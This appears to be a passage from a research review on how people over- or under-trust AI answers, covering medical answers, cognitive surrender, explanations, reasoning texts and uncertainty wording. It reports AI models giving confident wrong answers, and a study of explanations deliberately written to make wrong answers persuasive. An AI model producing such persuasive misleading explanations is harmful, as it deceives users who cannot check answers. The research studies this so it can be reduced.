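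People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When they did, they usually had reasons that would make sense for a human expert but can fail for a language model. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question about income and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also worked out which footballers were playing in which positions after some had swapped places, then failed on an almost identical question. Similarly, someone who sees a model adjust correctly for severity in the first hospital may expect it to handle the second, where adjusting is a mistake.

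A more capable model can be worse for its users if its successes lead them to trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it is always right. If they see the second model's successes and give it equal amounts of all three subjects, it is wrong a third of the time.

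The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally. When overconfidence in wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored highest (0.392).

Because the weighting is so heavy, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The result therefore means that people would be one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4 than in Alpaca on such questions, and making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score. The expectations also came from a small language model trained on the survey, not from people using GPT-4 or Alpaca.

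### Inaccurate medical answers

Patients often can't check a medical answer themselves. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and generated AI answers to them. Four doctors rated the AI answers, 44% of which had low accuracy by the researchers' rule.

Three hundred people without medical training then took part in three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or an AI system. They were right about half the time, but rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second, other participants rated answers without knowing the source. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as likely to follow them.

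One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI answered that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". That sounds careful, but it leaves out the cause, and a patient who doesn't know the cause is unlikely to notice.

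An answer was labeled "low accuracy" even if three doctors rated it "maybe" and the fourth rated it "yes", so some answers with that label may have been acceptable. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI ones. Participants couldn't detect the weaker AI answers, but part of the AI system's advantage may have come from comparison with badly written text.

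### Judging one's own work

AI help can also make people overestimate their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per problem. They solved about 13, three more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but they overestimated their score by four. A second study with 452 participants found the same pattern, even though it paid them for judging their performance accurately.

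People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so ChatGPT may not account for the full four-point overestimate. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but this difference between weak and strong performers disappeared when participants used ChatGPT. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

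People may not notice how readily they turn to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 20% of easy tasks, but they used it for 38%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator.

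Their three main experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

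Participants without the assistant got 46% of the questions right. Those with access got 71% right when the assistant was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions and, when they did, followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the assistant, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. That answer was the tempting one, and more than half of the unassisted answers were wrong. A better measure is the difference between the randomly assigned groups, which shows that wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points.

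That average includes people who never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did must be larger. Access to the assistant was random, so it can serve as an instrument, like the reminder letter in the earlier example. People consulted the assistant on 53% of the wrong-advice questions. If it affected only those who consulted it, dividing the 14-point loss by 53% gives a loss of about 27 points for them. The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of about 46 points.

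Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and accuracy over all the questions from 46% to about 51%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 20 points to 26, so most of the overconfidence was present without AI. Confidence did not fall reliably when participants received more wrong answers.

In another experiment, with 450 participants, some earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which helped.

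### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know an answer when AI offers them one. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

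In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied whether participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the last of these three, the AI answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI → AI | Correct, no AI → AI |
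|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Optional advice | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Optional advice, payment reminders | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Optional advice, payment reminders | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatic advice | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Automatic advice | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The advice led participants to give wrong answers instead of "I don't know", and it also lowered the share of correct answers, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves. Without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. In the experiment with payment reminders, participants without AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents.

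Whether delegating to a tool is sensible depends on what a person has reason to expect from it. Marcoccia and colleagues instead argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models has some reason to trust an AI answer about a film. The payments made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought the answer more than 50% likely to be right. The experiments therefore show that people didn't recognise an unusually bad source. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show what happens when the advice is usually correct.

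### Does plausibility replace evaluation?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for plausible wording taking the place of evaluation. They claim that users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. On this account, the problem persists even when every answer is accurate.

The experiments give some support to the idea of a feeling of knowing. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when using an assistant that was wrong half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants became more confident even though theirs was almost always wrong. Quattrociocchi and Capraro, two of the researchers behind the film experiments, also proposed Epistemia and interpret the results this way.

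It is less clear that fluent wording causes the effect. In both studies, the comparison group received no advice, so people might have followed the same wrong answers if they had come from a friend or a badly edited website. A group that received the same answers as single words, or from a named person, would help separate the effect of wording from the effect of advice in general. Steyvers and colleagues did vary the text, and found that longer explanations increased confidence without improving judgement, which is the most direct evidence that wording matters.

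In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers they had asked for and 7% of the correct ones. They were still evaluating the advice to some extent, so "replaces" is also too strong. In the later experiment, participants rejected wrong advice twice as often when they were given pay and feedback, so people evidently could judge the answers better than they usually did.

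Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that language models have no internal signal of uncertainty and must always produce an answer, so users who rely on them lose the option of leaving a question open. But the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested did have such a signal, since their probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A model can also respond with "I don't know" instead of an answer. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it declined to answer 96% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

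Whether relying on accurate answers does harm is harder to test, because most of these experiments measure harm by counting errors. People accept much of what they hear from doctors and read in encyclopedias without checking it, and they usually benefit. But relying on good answers can still hinder learning. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in mathematics by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower in exams than a control group.

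### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust AI too little. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues showing that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction called algorithm aversion. Vafa and colleagues similarly estimated, using a model of people's judgements, that seeing a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's expectations about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

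People also often give human advice less weight than it deserves. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, although averaging the two would have been more accurate. If someone guesses 100 and an adviser says 160, the person typically settles on about 120 instead of 130. Shekar and colleagues found that the stated source matters too, with people trusting accurate AI answers more when a label attributed them to a doctor.

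Underusing an assistant lowers accuracy when its advice is good. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted the assistant once or never. Without time pressure, these participants got 52% of the questions right, while those who used it more often got 80% right when the assistant was correct.

Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. If people always responded to the assistant's answers as they did in the first experiment, access to it would raise their accuracy above the unassisted 46% whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% of the questions right, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

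Whether a person should trust a model depends on how accurate it is on the kind of question they are asking, and the most direct way to learn this is from feedback on its answers. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants received feedback after every answer, but people seldom get it on causal questions. For example, a patient who follows a model's advice and recovers still doesn't know whether the treatment caused the recovery.

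## How showing the reasoning changes trust

A user who gets no feedback on a model's answers can still try to check its reasoning. Many chatbots show their written reasoning, a summary of it, or a separate explanation. Suppose a model says that 58% of patients would recover if the first hospital treated everyone. A reader can't tell from the figure alone how the model got it. If the model adds that 290 of the 500 treated patients recovered, a reader who knows about confounding can see that it used the observed rate and ignored how sick the patients were.

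A reader who doesn't know about confounding can check only the division, which is right, and may then trust the wrong answer more. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations may also persuade because people don't read them closely, judge them by their fluency, or assume that a system that explains itself is trustworthy.

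Researchers had found this problem in older AI systems. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct. Explanations from those systems typically marked the parts of the input that mattered most, while a language model writes an argument.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how different explanations affect people who can follow an argument but usually can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 was correct, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for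 every correct judgement.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers, one also saw DeepSeek-R1's full written reasoning, and one saw a summary of that reasoning. A different model wrote an argument for the answer for the fourth group, and arguments for and against the answer for the fifth.

False trust is the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. Multiplying it by the share of answers judged correct gives the share of all answers that are wrong but judged correct. When users see the full reasoning, this is 0.645 × 0.419, or about 27 in every 100 answers.

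| Shown with the answer | Judged correct | False trust | Wrong answers accepted per 100 shown | Share of right answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 27.1 | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% | 27.0 | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 25.5 | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 29.0 | 74% | 58% |
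| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 23.4 | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for full reasoning don't support this. People who saw it accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, but many more right ones, so 60% of their judgements were correct, compared with 54%. People who saw arguments for and against the answer were also correct 60% of the time. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but of right answers by 14.

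False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same population, so the explanations probably helped them somewhat.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points. The 7-point advantage of showing arguments for and against could easily be due to chance. The 15-point gain in right answers accepted with full reasoning could also be, though that is less likely.

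False trust also depends on how many answers are wrong. In this experiment half were, so someone who accepted everything would have had a false trust of 50%. If only 10 of every 100 answers had been wrong, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the full-reasoning group, they would have accepted about 5 wrong answers and 68 right ones. That would have made their false trust 7% instead of 42%, even though they were no better at spotting errors. The figures in the table are therefore not estimates of how often people are misled in everyday use.

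Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answers already existed. People's sense that they understand how a model reached an answer is evidently a poor guide to whether the explanation is faithful.

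### Errors that readers miss

Whether an explanation exposes a mistake depends partly on the kind of mistake. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had checked the reasoning and then, in most cases, inserted one type of error. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and how much they would trust the system on similar questions.

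| Inserted error | Said there was an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step or premise | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that people trusted the system when they agreed with its verdict, even if the reasoning was flawed. But contradictions and invented details clearly lowered both agreement and trust, so participants paid at least some attention to the reasoning. They had the most trouble with missing steps, which were also the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Ordinary readers might miss even more errors, since nobody asks them to look for any.

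Omissions are especially dangerous in answers to causal questions. An explanation that wrongly adjusts for severity in the second hospital, but doesn't mention when severity arose, could read exactly like a correct explanation for the first hospital. To spot the error, a reader would have to know that the timing was missing.

A confident tone made participants less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. Surveys that measure only reported trust would miss this effect.

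An explanation can also be written to make a wrong answer convincing. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested such explanations on more than 200 people. Participants reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with these explanations as in correct answers with ordinary ones. Trust held up best when the explanation resembled how experts in the field communicate, and dropped sharply when the style didn't suit the task.

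People were more easily misled on harder tasks, and more easily in fact-based fields such as medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Younger participants, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the most susceptible. Most participants said they based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system. Fan and colleagues found that trust gradually declined when participants repeatedly spotted misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of honest ones.

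### Misreading which steps matter

Even a reader who finds no error may misunderstand how a model used its written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning led to later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple school mathematics, then had the model regenerate a later sentence with randomness turned off. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as one of its causes.

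In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, and participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences had caused it to write this. One of the four restated the whole problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have continued with "So first, maybe I should find".

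Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions and got 29% right on average, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody got more than 48%, although there were bonuses for the best scores. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

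Deleting a sentence is an intervention, so it tests causation better than asking which sentences seem related. But it can miss a cause that has a backup. The 60 metres also appear in the original problem, so the model can still get the figure from there after the restatement is deleted. A participant who chose the restatement may have been right about what information the model used, and wrong only about whether that copy was necessary.

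If people choose sentences that contain the relevant facts, they will often choose ones the model does not need. This could help explain why participants scored 21% on Qwen's reasoning, which is below chance. They scored 38% on DeepSeek's.

Levy and colleagues show that people can't predict by reading how deleting part of a model's reasoning will affect its next sentence, so readers shouldn't assume that the answer depends on the step that looks most relevant. The test didn't measure effects on the final answer, and removing a phrase like "let me break this down" may only change the order in which the model says things. The experiment also doesn't show that people misunderstand the argument itself. The researchers didn't test reasoning written by people, where the effects of deletion might be just as hard to predict.

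### Reducing overtrust

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into two main groups: those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand how reliable the system is. Either kind can also make people reject good advice, so an experiment has to measure responses to right and wrong answers separately, as three experiments did.

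Kim and colleagues gave 308 people yes-or-no questions on obscure facts, along with a model's answer. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions and could search the web. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some participants, the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to half of the answers.

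In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law-school admission problems and then saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad. One group also saw a reminder to verify the advice, one saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and one saw an argument without the answer it supported.

| Measure | Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
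|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Sources, no explanation | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Sources added to an explanation | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 80% | 83% → 77% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | *I'm Not Sure, But…* | 89% → 90% | 67% → 52% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | *I'm Not Sure, But…* | 89% → 89% | 67% → 60% |
| Reminder to verify | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
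| Highlighted uncertainty | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% |
| Argument without a stated answer | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% |

The rates from these studies aren't directly comparable. Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, so accepting the advice meant changing one's mind. In the other two studies, some people would have given the advised answer anyway. For example, 35% of the medical answers from people without AI matched the search engine's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why their participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

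Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The links led to real, relevant pages, but some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Invented or irrelevant sources could therefore increase overtrust.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested how honest notes about an answer's sources, support or gaps affect trust. Twenty-one crowd workers compared pairs of answers in which one was better. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 of 300 with them. The improvement is large, but the notes practically identified the weaker answer, for instance by stating that it had no traceable origin. Even with notes, workers failed to prefer the better answer almost half the time, often because the other one seemed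 clearer or more practical.

Contradictions in an explanation can also alert readers to a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one answer put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. But the contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions might account for some of the gap. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how contradictions affect trust in right answers. A model that writes more consistently would remove this warning sign without necessarily giving better answers.

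### Saying "I'm not sure"

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people say they would rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's".

In the medical experiment, the researchers chose at random which answers would sound uncertain, so the wording contained no information about which ones were wrong. Even so, participants who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" got 73% of the questions right, while those who never saw it got 64% right. They reported searching the web for 34% of the uncertain answers and 23% of the others. They also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that sounded certain than people who never saw the phrase did, so the phrase seems to have made them more careful in general.

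The benefit probably depended on people being able to look things up. Those who had no AI answers searched for 93% of the questions and got 74% right, a slightly higher score than any group with AI. By contrast, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did not answer more accurately when a model's wording matched its confidence.

### When caution costs too much

Highlighting uncertain words reduced acceptance of bad advice by 18 points and good advice by 14. If both effects are real, highlighting improves decisions only when more than about 44% of the advice that people disagree with is bad. With a model that is usually right, it would worsen more decisions than it improved. For the argument without a stated answer, the threshold is about 30%. These thresholds are rough because the drops in acceptance of good advice were not statistically significant.

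The reminder to verify did better, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. In a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, the reminder did not significantly improve the balance between accepting good and bad advice. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

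All of their participants answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps. Related research gives reason to expect that it does. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Stricter measures of this kind improved decisions but made the system less pleasant to use.

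*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw an AI system's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI system alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI opinion first did better by about 9 points. The overall scores don't show whether answering first protected clinicians when the system was wrong. But when a system is this accurate, clinicians who keep their own first answer will often be rejecting a better one.
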